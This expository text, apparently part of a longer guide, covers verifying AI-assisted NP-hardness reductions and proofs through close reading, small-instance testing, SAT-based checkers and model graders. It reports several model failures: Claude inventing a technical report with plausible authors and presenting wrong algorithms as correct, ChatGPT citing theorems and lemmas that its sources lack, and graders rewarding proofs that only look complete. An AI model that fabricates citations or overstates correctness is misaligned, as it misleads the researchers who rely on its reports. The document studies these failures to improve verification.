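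One line omits a short step. To show that none of the sets $V_i$, $D_j^+$ and $D_j^-$ contains another, Rudolph compares the number and type of elements each one lacks. This distinguishes a $V_i$ from a $D_j^+$, which lacks three $x$'s and no $y$, but it doesn't distinguish two of the sets $D_j^+$ from each other, because each lacks three $x$'s. Those two sets differ because their clauses differ, a condition given in the first sentence of the construction, and since they are the same size, neither can contain the other. Under the four verdicts, this is an expository omission.

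### Attacking the converse

The converse starts from any closure operator whose pseudo-closed sets are exactly the family, and the definition doesn't require such an operator to encode an assignment. The operator might add $z$ to small sets, or close $V_1$ by adding both missing elements. The first line to test is therefore the one that extracts an assignment, which states that $\varphi(V_i)$ contains exactly one of $x_i$ and $y_i$.

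That line applies the sandwich property to $V_i$ and $T$, which gives $V_i \subsetneq \varphi(V_i) \subsetneq T$. So $\varphi$ cannot add $z$, which is outside $T$, and must add exactly one of the two elements of $T$ missing from $V_i$. The argument needs $T$ to be in the family, which agrees with the result of deleting $T$.

Now let $x_i$ be true if $\varphi(V_i)$ lacks $x_i$, and false if it lacks $y_i$. Suppose all three variables of some clause were true. Then $\varphi(V_a)$, $\varphi(V_b)$ and $\varphi(V_c)$ would be $T \setminus \{x_a\}$, $T \setminus \{x_b\}$ and $T \setminus \{x_c\}$. Each of these closed sets contains $D_j^+$, so each contains $\varphi(D_j^+)$. Their intersection is $T \setminus \{x_a, x_b, x_c\}$, which is $D_j^+$. So $D_j^+$ is closed, which contradicts the supposition that it is pseudo-closed.

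Rudolph writes that the analogous argument applies to a clause with three false variables. Each fact does have a counterpart: $\varphi(V_i)$ now lacks $y_i$, the three closed sets contain $D_j^-$, and their intersection is $D_j^-$. The proof does not depend on what $\varphi$ does to other sets.

### The eight cases of Lemma 17

In the forward direction, the prover has a satisfying assignment and must build an operator. For each set $Q$ in the family, Rudolph chooses one element $s_Q$ outside $Q$ and uses the rule that any set containing $Q$ must also contain $s_Q$. The operator $\varphi$ applies these rules until nothing changes. For $T$, the added element is $z$.

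The sandwich property would fail if one rule added an element that triggered another rule, and so on, until a smaller set in the family had grown to include all of $T$. To rule this out, the proof uses a witness element $w_i$ for each variable, which is $x_i$ if the variable is true and $y_i$ if it is false. Lemma 17 states that no rule belonging to a $V$, $D^+$ or $D^-$ set adds a witness element.

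| Set $Q$ | Element $s_Q$ added | $x_i$ true, so $w_i = x_i$ | $x_i$ false, so $w_i = y_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_i$ | $y_i$ if $x_i$ is true, otherwise $x_i$ | The rule adds $y_i$ | The rule adds $x_i$ |
| $V_m$ with $m \ne i$ | $x_m$ or $y_m$ | Different index | Different index |
| $D_j^+$ | $x_\ell$, for a false variable $x_\ell$ of the clause | $x_\ell$ is false and $x_i$ is true, so $\ell \ne i$ | The rule adds an $x$, and $w_i$ is a $y$ |
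| $D_j^-$ | $y_h$, for a true variable $x_h$ of the clause | The rule adds a $y$, and $w_i$ is an $x$ | $x_h$ is true and $x_i$ is false, so $h \ne i$ |

Six of the eight cells follow from the labels and indices alone. The other two depend on which variable of the clause the rule selected. If the rule for $D_j^+$ could add any of the three missing elements, it might add a witness, and the proof would fail in only one cell. Rudolph writes out all eight cases. A version that gave the first two and added "the remaining cases are similar" would have hidden the two that use the assignment.

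By the lemma, each set $T \setminus \{w_i\}$ is closed, because every rule that applies inside it adds an element already in the set. We still have to show that each smaller set in the family lacks some witness and so stays below $T$. The set $V_i$ lacks $w_i$. The set $D_j^+$ lacks $x_i for each variable in its clause. At least one of these variables is true, so its witness is $x_i$. Similarly, the set $D_j^-$ lacks the witness of a false variable.

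Noting what each line uses provides a useful check here. The argument for $D_j^+$ needs a false variable to define the rule, and then a true one to stop the chain reaction. A proof that needed only one of the two would be suspect, because it would make no real use of "not all equal".

### The last line and the theorem

A reader who has underlined "exactly" expects the final induction to have two halves, and it does. It shows that every set in the family is pseudo-closed and that no other set is. For the second half, suppose a set $P$ outside the family were pseudo-closed. Since $P$ is not closed, some rule applies to it, so $P$ contains a set $Q$ from the family and lacks $s_Q$. But $Q$ is a smaller pseudo-closed set, so $P$ must contain $\varphi(Q)$, which includes $s_Q$, a contradiction.

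A writer in a hurry could well have stopped after the first half, and the proof would then not have fully established the claim in its last sentence. The gap could have been repaired, because Rudolph observes elsewhere in the paper that any subfamily of a valid family is valid.

The theorem claims NP-completeness, so the paper must also show that yes-instances have short witnesses. A full table of $\varphi$ would have $2^{|S|}$ entries, too many for a short witness, so Rudolph uses only the closures of the sets in the family. A known polynomial-time algorithm recovers the pseudo-closed sets from those closures. This argument predates the work with Claude.

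One of the paper's reviewers asked what NP-completeness had to do with Ganter's question, which was about necessary and sufficient conditions. In response, Rudolph added a theorem that no first-order sentence (one that can refer to elements and the listed sets, but not to arbitrary subsets) describes the valid families, whether or not P equals NP. The proof is a sketch, and one of its steps is that hardness is "easily" preserved under a much weaker kind of reduction. This is plausible for a map this simple, but Rudolph doesn't write out the argument, so a careful reader would mark the step as open.

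### How Rudolph worked with the model

The finished proof is easy to read partly because of the work that came before the write-up. Over a few days, Rudolph gave Claude an earlier paper on pseudo-closed sets, asked for a summary, and then posed the problem. The first attempts failed, and for a long time it was unclear whether the problem was hard or had a fast algorithm. So when a hardness proof got stuck, Rudolph asked Claude to turn the obstacle into an algorithm, and when an algorithm got stuck, he asked it to turn that obstacle into a hardness proof.

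Several times Claude presented a polynomial-time algorithm as correct. Rudolph had it test each one, along with important lemmas, on positive and negative instances, some his and some Claude's. These tests very often exposed a mistake. He also objected to every vague statement, more harshly than he would have with a colleague. After each stretch of trial and error, he asked for a clean write-up of what remained.

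Near the end, Claude had a correct proof in two stages. It reduced Monotone NAE-3SAT to a problem Claude had invented, then reduced that problem to pseudo-closed families. Rudolph pressed for a direct reduction, which was considerably shorter. With the direct version, the reader doesn't have to work through the definition of the intermediate problem or the link between the two stages.

The errors he records range from confusing $\subseteq$ with $\supseteq$ to inventing a 2024 technical report on recognising pseudo-closed sets by two authors with plausible names. But Claude also picked Monotone NAE-3SAT as the source problem, after attempts to reduce directly from 3SAT had failed.

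Rudolph stresses that the attempt was unplanned and that his observations are anecdotal. He did not compare his way of working with another, so nobody can tell which of his habits helped, but he has published the whole exchange for others to examine. Although he directed every stage of the conversation, he felt he had only a loose grasp of the material until he reworked the text himself afterward.

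### A proof its reader preferred to replace

Reading a proof line by line assumes that the reader can hold it in mind. In *Even more on AI and math*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a proof that he could not hold in mind. He had posed two open problems in 2015, and neither he nor the people he passed them to had solved them. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave the first to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it try to prove NP-hardness. The model returned a proof on its first attempt, after nearly an hour.

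The proof was more than seven pages long. Conitzer works in the area, yet he had trouble seeing the idea or remembering all the notation at once. He and O'Donnell repeatedly questioned the model about the proof and had it check many examples, and the model found no fault. Conitzer then decided that proving the theorem himself would be easier than reading the machine's proof. His own proof is two pages long and gives a slightly stronger result. He adds that it helped to know which way the answer would go.

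Conitzer suspects that the longer proof is correct. But a second proof of the same theorem is evidence only for the theorem, and it leaves the first text as unread as before. The longer proof could still lack a case, much as the Induced Matching answer reached a true conclusion with a step missing. Its verdict remains "verification incomplete". (How much the model's failure to find a fault is worth is a question for the section on model graders.)

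He also wonders whether the trouble was his own reading, but he describes the proof as one whose author kept pushing through complications where most people would have looked for a simpler route. Little stops a model from doing this, since extra cases and notation take it only computing time to produce, but the reader has to work through them.

Some researchers now treat readability as a result worth publishing. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) settles an open question about computing how sensitive certain neural networks are to small changes in their input. Several other groups settled it independently at about the same time, and one of the proofs came from an automated pipeline of AI agents.

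The pipeline's proof and the one by Das and colleagues both start from the problem of finding a clique with one vertex from each of $k$ groups. Das and colleagues' construction uses $2k$ dimensions, one fewer than the pipeline's, but they say the paper's main purpose is to give a clear geometric explanation. They include a second reduction because it gives a different insight.

An author can also publish before finishing the line-by-line reading and say so in a sentence, so that the next reader knows where to begin. Liu (2026), in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps*, gives a proof of more than 80 pages about how quickly a sequence of random rotations becomes thoroughly mixed. Liu produced it in about three days of work with OpenAI's Codex and a further day of repairs. Liu treats agreement among AI agents as a reason to check further, never as proof. Liu has reviewed the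 statements, the overall structure and the main reductions, but not every technical derivation line by line, and labels the paper a "preliminary proof report".

### First readings that did not hold

Even expert readers misjudge proofs at first. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. That same day, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

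Six days later, OpenAI revised its view in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It said that at least five attempts were probably correct, but that the attempt at problem 2, which it had first thought likely correct, now seemed to be wrong. The company changed its mind because of the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. The readers were competent and had good reason to be careful in public. A week is also short compared with journal refereeing, which takes months.

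The second round, in June, had stricter rules. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems and ran the tests themselves. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic teams had built the other three on top of public models. Thirty specialists graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and every solution had at least two graders.

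Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system solved six or seven problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five, and attributes the uncertainty to solutions on the edge of the pass mark. None of the problems came from complexity theory, and newer models have since appeared, so the scores are weak evidence about AI-written hardness proofs today.

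When referees could not decide whether a gap called for minor or major revisions, the organisers told them to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without seeing the correction themselves. If so, the gap was minor and the solution passed. The same question is useful for reductions, where it separates an expository omission from a proof gap. In the Independent Set proof, a reader could trust someone else to add a missing line about unassigned variables, but would want to check the corrected converse if the original had ignored the conflict edges.

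Referees kept finding that the solutions treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some steps rested on unspecified "standard arguments", others on papers that did not contain the cited result. A few cases show how differently such a hole can look on the page:

- On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem.
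- On a problem in probability, it took two key lemmas from sources that do not state them. A slightly weaker form of one lemma would already yield an open conjecture.
- On a problem about random processes, it cited a result as holding everywhere that holds only almost everywhere. The solution itself had called this the key point, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-specialist would have had trouble isolating the error.
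- The system from the University of California, Los Angeles, proved a weaker theorem than the one in the geometry problem, at length and with many trivial steps.

In the first three, a citation stands in for the missing mathematics. A reader should therefore open the citations and compare the exact hypotheses, not just the topic. In a paper by a careful human author, a long passage often marks a difficult step. Here length was a poor guide to where to spend time, and the short sentence between two thorough lemmas deserved the closer look.

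### More proofs than readers

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI-written solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". Thirty specialists refereed 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each at a two-day meeting. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. At that rate, checking them in two days would take about 555 specialists, and more if the manuscripts are longer than the solutions.

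*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that the model behind them had worked on about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Many of the proofs have a Lean version that a computer can check. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without one could have issues, and promised to correct them quickly and keep every earlier version public. This policy deals with errors after publication and leaves the search for them largely to readers.

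The company acted on the advice of a group of mathematicians it had consulted, who recommended publishing without waiting for people to check the results, or even to understand them all, according to 王 (2026), in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*, which draws on reporting by *Nature*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London supported the decision, arguing that people waste effort if they keep working towards theorems that already have proofs. The argument is good for correct results, but if a manuscript has an undetected gap, early publication may lead people to abandon a problem that is still open.

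In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could verify the solutions. He follows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes in describing a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to. On this view, a proof is incomplete until someone has questioned it.

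The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a well-known earlier version of this objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that a written proof does not make a theorem credible by itself. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. The three were arguing against the idea of proving computer programs correct. They thought such proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to read or pass on, and so would never earn that kind of trust.

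The best reply is that people can scrutinize the checker instead of each proof. A program that verifies formal proofs can have a small core that many people read, use and try to break. Once they trust it, they need to study only the statement of each new theorem, however long its proof. Friedman accepts much of this. He regards Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic and believes the results it has verified, but he calls that belief basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

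The reply answers doubts about whether a theorem is true only if a formal version exists and its statement matches the prose. It helps less with understanding, which Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, considers just as important. Mathematicians want to know which hypothesis the result depends on and which part of an argument they can reuse, and they can't learn either from a certificate.

Trombetti expects AI systems to produce more mathematics than people can read, and has set up a public site for examining such proofs together. Readers can point out gaps, propose repairs, simplify an argument or certify that it appears correct, and the site would credit checking as a contribution. Someone who has checked only the converse direction of a hardness proof can record that, so the next reader can start with the reduction's running time.

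## Running a reduction on small instances

The map in a reduction is an algorithm, so a computer can run it on many small instances and check whether each has the same yes-or-no answer as the instance it maps to. This takes little expert time, and the result doesn't depend on how fluently the proof is written.

### The test

To test a map from problem A to problem B:

1. Write the map as a program that follows the text literally.
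2. Choose a size bound and list every instance of A up to that size, with every value of any threshold $k$.
3. Solve each instance by brute force, trying every possible witness.
4. Apply the map and solve the constructed instance of B in the same way.
5. If the two answers differ, report the instance. If they never differ, report the bound.

Writing the program can reveal omissions in the proof or hide them. If the proof says "add edges to avoid conflicts", the programmer has to decide which edges to add. A capable model may well add the right ones without comment, and the program then passes even though the proof never specified them. The programmer should therefore list every decision the proof left open.

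The test instances must include no-instances, because a faulty converse shows up only when a no-instance becomes a yes-instance. In 3SAT with three different variables per clause, each clause rules out one eighth of the assignments, so every formula with at most seven clauses is satisfiable. Three variables allow eight different clauses, and of the 256 sets of these clauses, only the full set is unsatisfiable. A test that stopped at seven clauses would wrongly accept a reduction to Independent Set that omits the conflict edges and so turns every formula into a yes-instance.

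### The biclique map on up to six vertices

The o1 model's map from Clique to Balanced Biclique fails this test when $G$ is a single edge, because it does not join each vertex to its own copy. With those edges added, the map puts the vertices of $G$ on one side and their copies on the other, and joins $u$ to $v'$ whenever $u = v$ or $uv$ is an edge. The question is then whether the new graph has a biclique with $k$ vertices on each side.

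If we ignore vertex names, there are 52 graphs with one to five vertices (1, 2, 4, 11 and 34 respectively). Testing each graph with every $k$ from 1 to its number of vertices gives 231 comparisons. We can show with a short argument that the repaired map passes all of them.

The forward direction now holds, so a failure must be a biclique in the constructed graph without a matching clique in $G$. Let $X$ be the set of $k$ vertices chosen on the first side, and $Y$ the set of $k$ vertices whose copies were chosen on the second. Any vertex of $X$ and any vertex of $Y$ are then either equal or adjacent in $G$. Let $C = X \cap Y$, $P = X \setminus C$, and $Q = Y \setminus C$. The sets $P$ and $Q$ are disjoint, and each has size $m = k - |C|$. The vertices of $C$ are adjacent to each other and to everything in $P$ and $Q$, and every vertex of $P$ is adjacent to every vertex of $Q$.

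- If $m = 0$, then $C$ is a clique of size $k$.
- If $m = 1$, then $C$ and the one vertex of $P$ form a clique of size $k$.
- If $m = 2$, then $C$, one vertex of $P$ and one vertex of $Q$ form a clique of size $k$.

A failure therefore needs $m \ge 3$, so any graph that fails has at least six vertices in $P$ and $Q$ together.

On six vertices, a failure must have three vertices in $P$, three in $Q$, none in $C$, and $k = 3$. If two vertices of $P$ were adjacent, they would form a clique of size 3 with any vertex of $Q$. So $P$ contains no edges, and by the same argument neither does $Q$. The graph is therefore $K_{3,3}$, the only one of the 156 graphs on six vertices that exposes the fault.

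A tester who stopped at five vertices would find agreement in all 231 comparisons. Going up to six adds 936 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly, and one of them refutes the map. Random testing would be a poor substitute here because only ten of the 32,768 graphs on six named vertices are copies of $K_{3,3}$. A uniform random sample of 20 graphs would have only about a 0.6 percent chance of including one.

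For this map, we can calculate a sufficient bound for each $k$. If the map fails on $G$, deleting every vertex outside $X$ and $Y$ preserves the biclique and creates no new clique, so the map also fails on the smaller graph, which has at most $2k$ vertices. Testing all graphs with up to four vertices therefore proves the map correct for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ on graphs of every size, while $k = 3$ requires testing graphs with up to six vertices. Without such an argument, agreement up to some bound is only evidence about larger instances.

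### Running the recipe as well

A program can also run the converse's recipe for converting witnesses back. In the biclique proof, the recipe returns the vertices chosen on the first side as a clique. Let $G$ be a cycle of four vertices, numbered in order, and let $k = 2$. Both answers are yes, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. But vertices 1 and 3, together with the copies of 2 and 4, form a biclique, and the recipe returns 1 and 3, which are not adjacent. Running the recipe therefore exposes the error on a graph with four vertices, while comparing answers needs a graph with six.

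As with the Induced Matching proof, the program should run the recipe on every witness, because other bicliques in the same constructed graph convert correctly, and testing only those would miss the error. If the recipe fails on any witness, the proof's argument is wrong, but its map may still be a correct reduction.

### How hard the check is

Let $f$ be the map. Write $V_A(x,w)$ for "$w$ is a witness for the instance $x$ of A", and $V_B$ for the same relation in B. At a fixed size, the map is correct if every instance $x$ of that size satisfies

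$$\exists w\; V_A(x,w) \iff \exists w'\; V_B(f(x),w').$$

We can split this into its two directions:

- Forward: for every $x$ and $w$ there is a $w'$ such that, if $V_A(x,w)$ holds, so does $V_B(f(x),w')$.
- Converse: for every $x$ and $w'$ there is a $w$ such that, if $V_B(f(x),w')$ holds, so does $V_A(x,w)$.

Both have the form "for every … there is …", followed by a condition checkable in polynomial time. Requiring both at once keeps that form, because all the "for every" parts can come first. Questions of this form make up the class $\Pi_2^p$, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP, whose questions need only a single "there is".

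*A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) proves that checking a map at a fixed size is as hard as any problem in $\Pi_2^p$. The proof reduces from statements of the form "for every $u$ there is a $v$ such that $R(u,v)$". For any such statement, let the source problem be to decide whether a given $u$ has such a $v$, let every instance of the target problem be a yes-instance, and let the map leave $u$ unchanged. This map is correct exactly when the statement is true.

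SAT solvers decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable and can often handle very large formulas, but they cannot in general check a reduction $f$ from $A$ to $B$ on all small instances in one run. A solver searches for an object that meets given conditions. A counterexample to the reduction is an instance with a witness on one side and none on the other, and the absence of a witness has no known short certificate. A tester can instead solve instances one at a time, or use the proof's recipes for converting witnesses. If the proof gives a function $g$ that converts witnesses, the forward direction becomes "for every $x$ and $w$, if $V_A(x,w)$ holds, so does $V_B(f(x),g(x,w))$", where $V_A$ and $V_B$ check witnesses for the two problems. A counterexample to this statement is a single pair $(x,w)$, which a solver can search for.

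Janičić (2025), in *A SAT-based Approach for Specification, Analysis, and Justification of Reductions*, uses recipes in this way. One example reduces Clique to Vertex Cover by swapping edges and non-edges, and converts a clique into the set of all vertices outside it. The program leaves the graph's edges unspecified, so one solver run covers every graph of a given size. For 50 vertices and $k = 20$, the solver took about two seconds to establish that none of the $2^{1225}$ possible graphs is a counterexample.

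The method only partly worked for a reduction from 3SAT to three-colouring a graph. An assignment does not determine the colours inside the clause gadgets, so a satisfying assignment combined with a bad colouring of a gadget would look like a counterexample to the forward direction. Janičić therefore checked only the converse, where the colouring determines the assignment. The check took about 42 seconds for 10 variables and 15 clauses. The result holds for all formulas of that size, but Janičić stresses that it is not a general proof.

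### Maps that a program can check at every size

No general procedure can decide whether a map is correct on instances of every size. Given a correct reduction $f$ from 3SAT to Independent Set and any program $T$, we can build a new map that first runs $T$ for as many steps as the formula has symbols. The map then outputs $f$ of the formula if $T$ has not stopped, and a fixed yes-instance if it has. This map runs in polynomial time. If $T$ never stops, the map is correct. If $T$ stops after a million steps, the map is wrong on every unsatisfiable formula with at least a million symbols and right on everything shorter. A procedure that checked all maps would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

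Restricting the maps can make the question decidable. Grange, Vehlken and colleagues define "cookbook reductions" in *Specification and Automatic Verification of Computational Reductions* (2024). These reductions add a copy of a fixed piece to the target for every occurrence of a small pattern in the source, such as a vertex, an edge or a pair of vertices with no edge between them. The repaired biclique map has this form, since each vertex produces two joined vertices and each edge produces two more edges between the sides. Grange, Vehlken and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a cookbook reduction is correct in the following cases, among others.

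| Maps | Source problem | Target problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cookbook reductions with patterns of bounded size | Any fixed problem | A fixed problem definable in first-order logic |
| Edge gadgets, which replace every edge with a copy of one graph | Any fixed problem | A fixed problem definable in monadic second-order logic |
| All cookbook reductions | Any problem defined by an existential first-order formula | Any problem defined by an existential first-order formula |

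First-order formulas can use "for all vertices" and "there is a vertex". Existential first-order formulas use only "there is", which is enough to express that a graph has a clique of size 3. Monadic second-order formulas can also refer to sets of vertices, so they can express that a graph can be properly coloured with three colours.

Only the second row helps directly with NP-hardness proofs. An algorithm can check a fixed first-order formula in polynomial time by trying every vertex for each variable, so no target in the first or third row is NP-hard unless P equals NP. A check from the third row can still refute a more general map at one value of $k$, as with the biclique map at $k = 3$.

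Decidability also doesn't guarantee a usable program. For the first two rows, the proof sorts all maps into finitely many types and shows that maps of the same type are either all correct or all wrong. An algorithm then needs only a finite table of the correct types, but the proof doesn't give a general way to fill it in.

For some pairs of problems, Grange and colleagues give explicit conditions for a reduction to be correct. A feedback vertex set is a set of vertices whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. One way to reduce Vertex Cover, with a fixed threshold $k$, to finding a feedback vertex set of size at most $k$ is to replace every edge with a gadget attached at the edge's two endpoints. Such a reduction is correct exactly when the gadget contains a cycle and removing either endpoint alone destroys all the gadget's cycles. A triangle with two corners at the endpoints meets both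 conditions. Checking one small graph, the gadget, therefore shows whether the reduction is correct for source graphs of every size. When a condition fails, an algorithm can efficiently produce a counterexample. Courses with more than 300 students in Bochum and Dortmund have used a prototype based on this work.

### Tools built for students

Teachers had reason to automate this test long before language models wrote proofs, because students hand in many wrong reductions and each needs its own counterexample. *Automatic Evaluation of Reductions between NP-Complete Problems* (Creus, Fernández and Godoy, 2014) describes an online judge for reduction exercises. A student writes the map in REDNP, a small language similar to C. The teacher supplies test instances and two trusted reductions to satisfiability, one from the source problem and one from the target. For each test, the judge translates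 the original instance and the one the student's map produces into formulas, runs a SAT solver on both and compares the answers. If they differ, it rejects the submission and shows the counterexample.

Creus and colleagues wanted a verdict within five seconds, so they kept the test instances small. The constructed instance is larger than the original. For example, the standard reduction from directed to undirected Hamiltonian cycle replaces every vertex with three. Translating the constructed instance into satisfiability enlarges it again. Creus and colleagues found that small but conceptually difficult instances produced large, difficult formulas.

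Small tests also fail to catch a program that solves the source instance by brute force and then outputs a fixed instance with the right answer. REDNP discourages this by giving the program no structured memory apart from its input and output, which makes an exhaustive search hard to write. Creus and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully guarantee polynomial running time.

*Karp* (Zhang, Hartline and Dimoulas, 2022) presents a language that automates more of the work. The user describes each problem's instances and how to check a witness, and the system derives a solver and a random instance generator from that description. The user then writes the map and a procedure for converting witnesses in each direction. In each round, the system generates an instance, applies the map and compares the answers for the two instances. If both are yes, it also converts a witness in each direction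 and checks the results.

The recipes make the test more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a map from 3SAT to Independent Set that omits the triangle edges, applied to

$$(x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\neg x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_4).$$

Both answers are yes. But without the triangles, an independent set of size 2 can consist of $x_1$ and $x_3$ from the first clause. The recipe sets those two variables to true and the others to false, which leaves the second clause unsatisfied.

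Karp also found a mistake in a prominent online textbook's reduction from 3SAT to the Hamiltonian cycle problem on directed graphs. The reduction mapped an unsatisfiable formula with three variables and eight clauses to a graph with a Hamiltonian cycle, because it lacked vertices that restrict how a route can move from one clause gadget to the next.

To evaluate the system, Zhang and colleagues programmed 25 reductions from a standard algorithms textbook and then wrote incorrect versions of ten. Five of the errors came from students, and the other five from the researchers' own attempts and other people's solutions. Karp found all ten errors, most of them within ten random instances and all within 20. Average detection times ranged from 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. One student error was ignoring isolated vertices in a reduction to Dominating Set, the same oversight found earlier with the case table.

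Testing a correct reduction on ten instances took less than a second in the quickest cases. The slowest, a reduction to a problem about connecting chosen vertices with a tree, averaged 56 seconds, and two other graph problems took 26 and 36 seconds. The language could not express seven of the textbook's exercises. For four source problems, including Subset Sum, the standard generators did not produce a good mix of yes- and no-instances, so the researchers had to write their own generators.

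The Karp language allows only polynomial-time maps. It distinguishes numbers that count objects from numbers written in binary, and forbids loops over binary numbers because they could take exponentially many steps.

AI agents now write reductions in general-purpose programming languages. Pan and colleagues assembled a library of 265 such reductions, with tests that also convert solutions back to the source problem. Most model-written proofs are in prose, and DiCicco and colleagues suggested translating them into code or into Karp so that a program could check them. In later work, they store each reduction as a structured record, with separate fields for the construction and the two directions of the proof. The fields still contain ordinary sentences, so someone has to turn the construction into a program and decide what any vague instruction means.

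### What small instances cannot show

Comparing answers tests only the map, so it cannot reveal a step missing from the proof. Running the recipes tests part of the argument, but a recipe can work on every small instance even when the proof contains no argument that it works on larger ones.

Some constructions behave differently on small inputs by design. Gao's version of the lattice reduction uses brute force below a certain number of variables, so a test on formulas that small would never reach the construction.

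Other outputs are too large for any computer to store in full, let alone solve. The tables in Hair and Sahai's reduction have more than $10^{22}$ columns even for the shortest formulas.

A tester can still run the early stages of such a construction separately. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, Gao's system of quadratic equations has 12 unknowns, so modulo 2 there are only 4,096 vectors to try. An exhaustive search would find no nonzero solution to the full system, but it would find one if the equations for the auxiliary variables were missing. Testing satisfiable formulas would not reveal that omission, because their systems have a nonzero solution either way.

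## Language models as graders of proofs

Someone has to read a written proof to find a missing step. Expert readers are scarce, so researchers increasingly give this job to a second language model. The model can read a long proof in minutes and is often good at spotting false statements, but it is less reliable at noticing a missing step when every statement in the proof is true.

### How a model grader works

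The grader's prompt contains the problem, the proof and instructions for scoring. It may also include a reference solution (a proof known to be correct) and a rubric that lists the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them. The model returns a verdict or a score, usually with an explanation. Researchers evaluate a grader by comparing its scores with those that human experts gave the same proofs.

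An omission leaves the grader no false sentence to refute, so the grader has to compare the text with a list of what should be there. The text seldom includes a warning that something is missing. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,700 incorrect proofs by language models and found only 114 in which the model admitted that it could not solve the problem.

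AbsenceBench (2025) tested whether language models could identify lines removed from a document when given both the original and the edited copy. Even leading models often made mistakes. Finding missing steps in a new proof is harder, because the grader has no complete version to compare it with.

### The Open Proof Corpus

In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues assembled the first large set of machine-written competition proofs with human verdicts. Over four weeks, 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics labelled 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect. Six models had written the proofs, and 43 percent were correct.

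"Correct" meant that a proof would earn at least five points out of seven. A proof could therefore miss an edge case if the case was easy to settle, or skip a step that followed with little work. It failed if it called a step trivial when the step was not immediately obvious. This standard is sensible for an olympiad but risky for reductions. In the reduction from Vertex Cover to Dominating Set, for example, deleting isolated vertices takes one line, but omitting it leads to wrong answers.

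Two judges independently labelled about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree with probability $(1-p)^2 + p^2$, so $p$ is about 5 percent. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error.

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested model graders on 292 of the proofs, 36 percent of which were correct. GPT-5 matched the human label on 89.3 percent of them and o3 on 83.1 percent. GPT-4.1 matched it on 61.4 percent, less than the 64 percent it would have scored by calling every proof incorrect. They concluded that the best models judged proofs as well as people did.

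That conclusion applied mainly to school-level competition problems. On 560 proofs of undergraduate problems, GPT-5 fell to 83.6 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.4 to 70.9 percent. Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the figures now describe an early stage of model grading.

### What a marking scheme adds

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) asked graders for a score from 0 to 7 instead of a yes or no. Experts scored 435 proofs of 145 competition problems, and the researchers varied what each model grader could see. The table gives the results for o3.

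| What o3 received besides the problem and the proof | Average distance from the expert score | Average score minus expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| A reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| A marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 was too generous, especially to bad proofs. It scored proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points higher than it did with both documents. On one Putnam problem, it gave a proof all seven points without them and one point with them. The inflation was also large on problems that o3 could not solve itself, probably because it had little basis for judging how much of a proof was missing when it didn't know how the proof should go.

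These results are inflated because the experts had used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20, still lower than with the reference solution alone. In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, a reference solution hardly changed the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts. The task may explain the difference, because awarding partial credit requires a measure of progress.

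Their best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both documents. It scored 10.8 percent of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2 percent more than one point too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs that its runs had badly misgraded. They attribute some inflated scores to "appearance-of-completeness", where a solution has the sections, lemmas and final condition that the marking scheme leads the grader to expect, but its central claim is false.

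The name suggests a missing step, but the example contains a false one. Two other patterns are closer to missing steps. ProofGrader sometimes treated a fatal gap as a minor lack of justification. It also rewarded elaborate methods without checking that the conditions they needed were met, as in a proof that assigned heights to points but never showed that certain paths did not cross.

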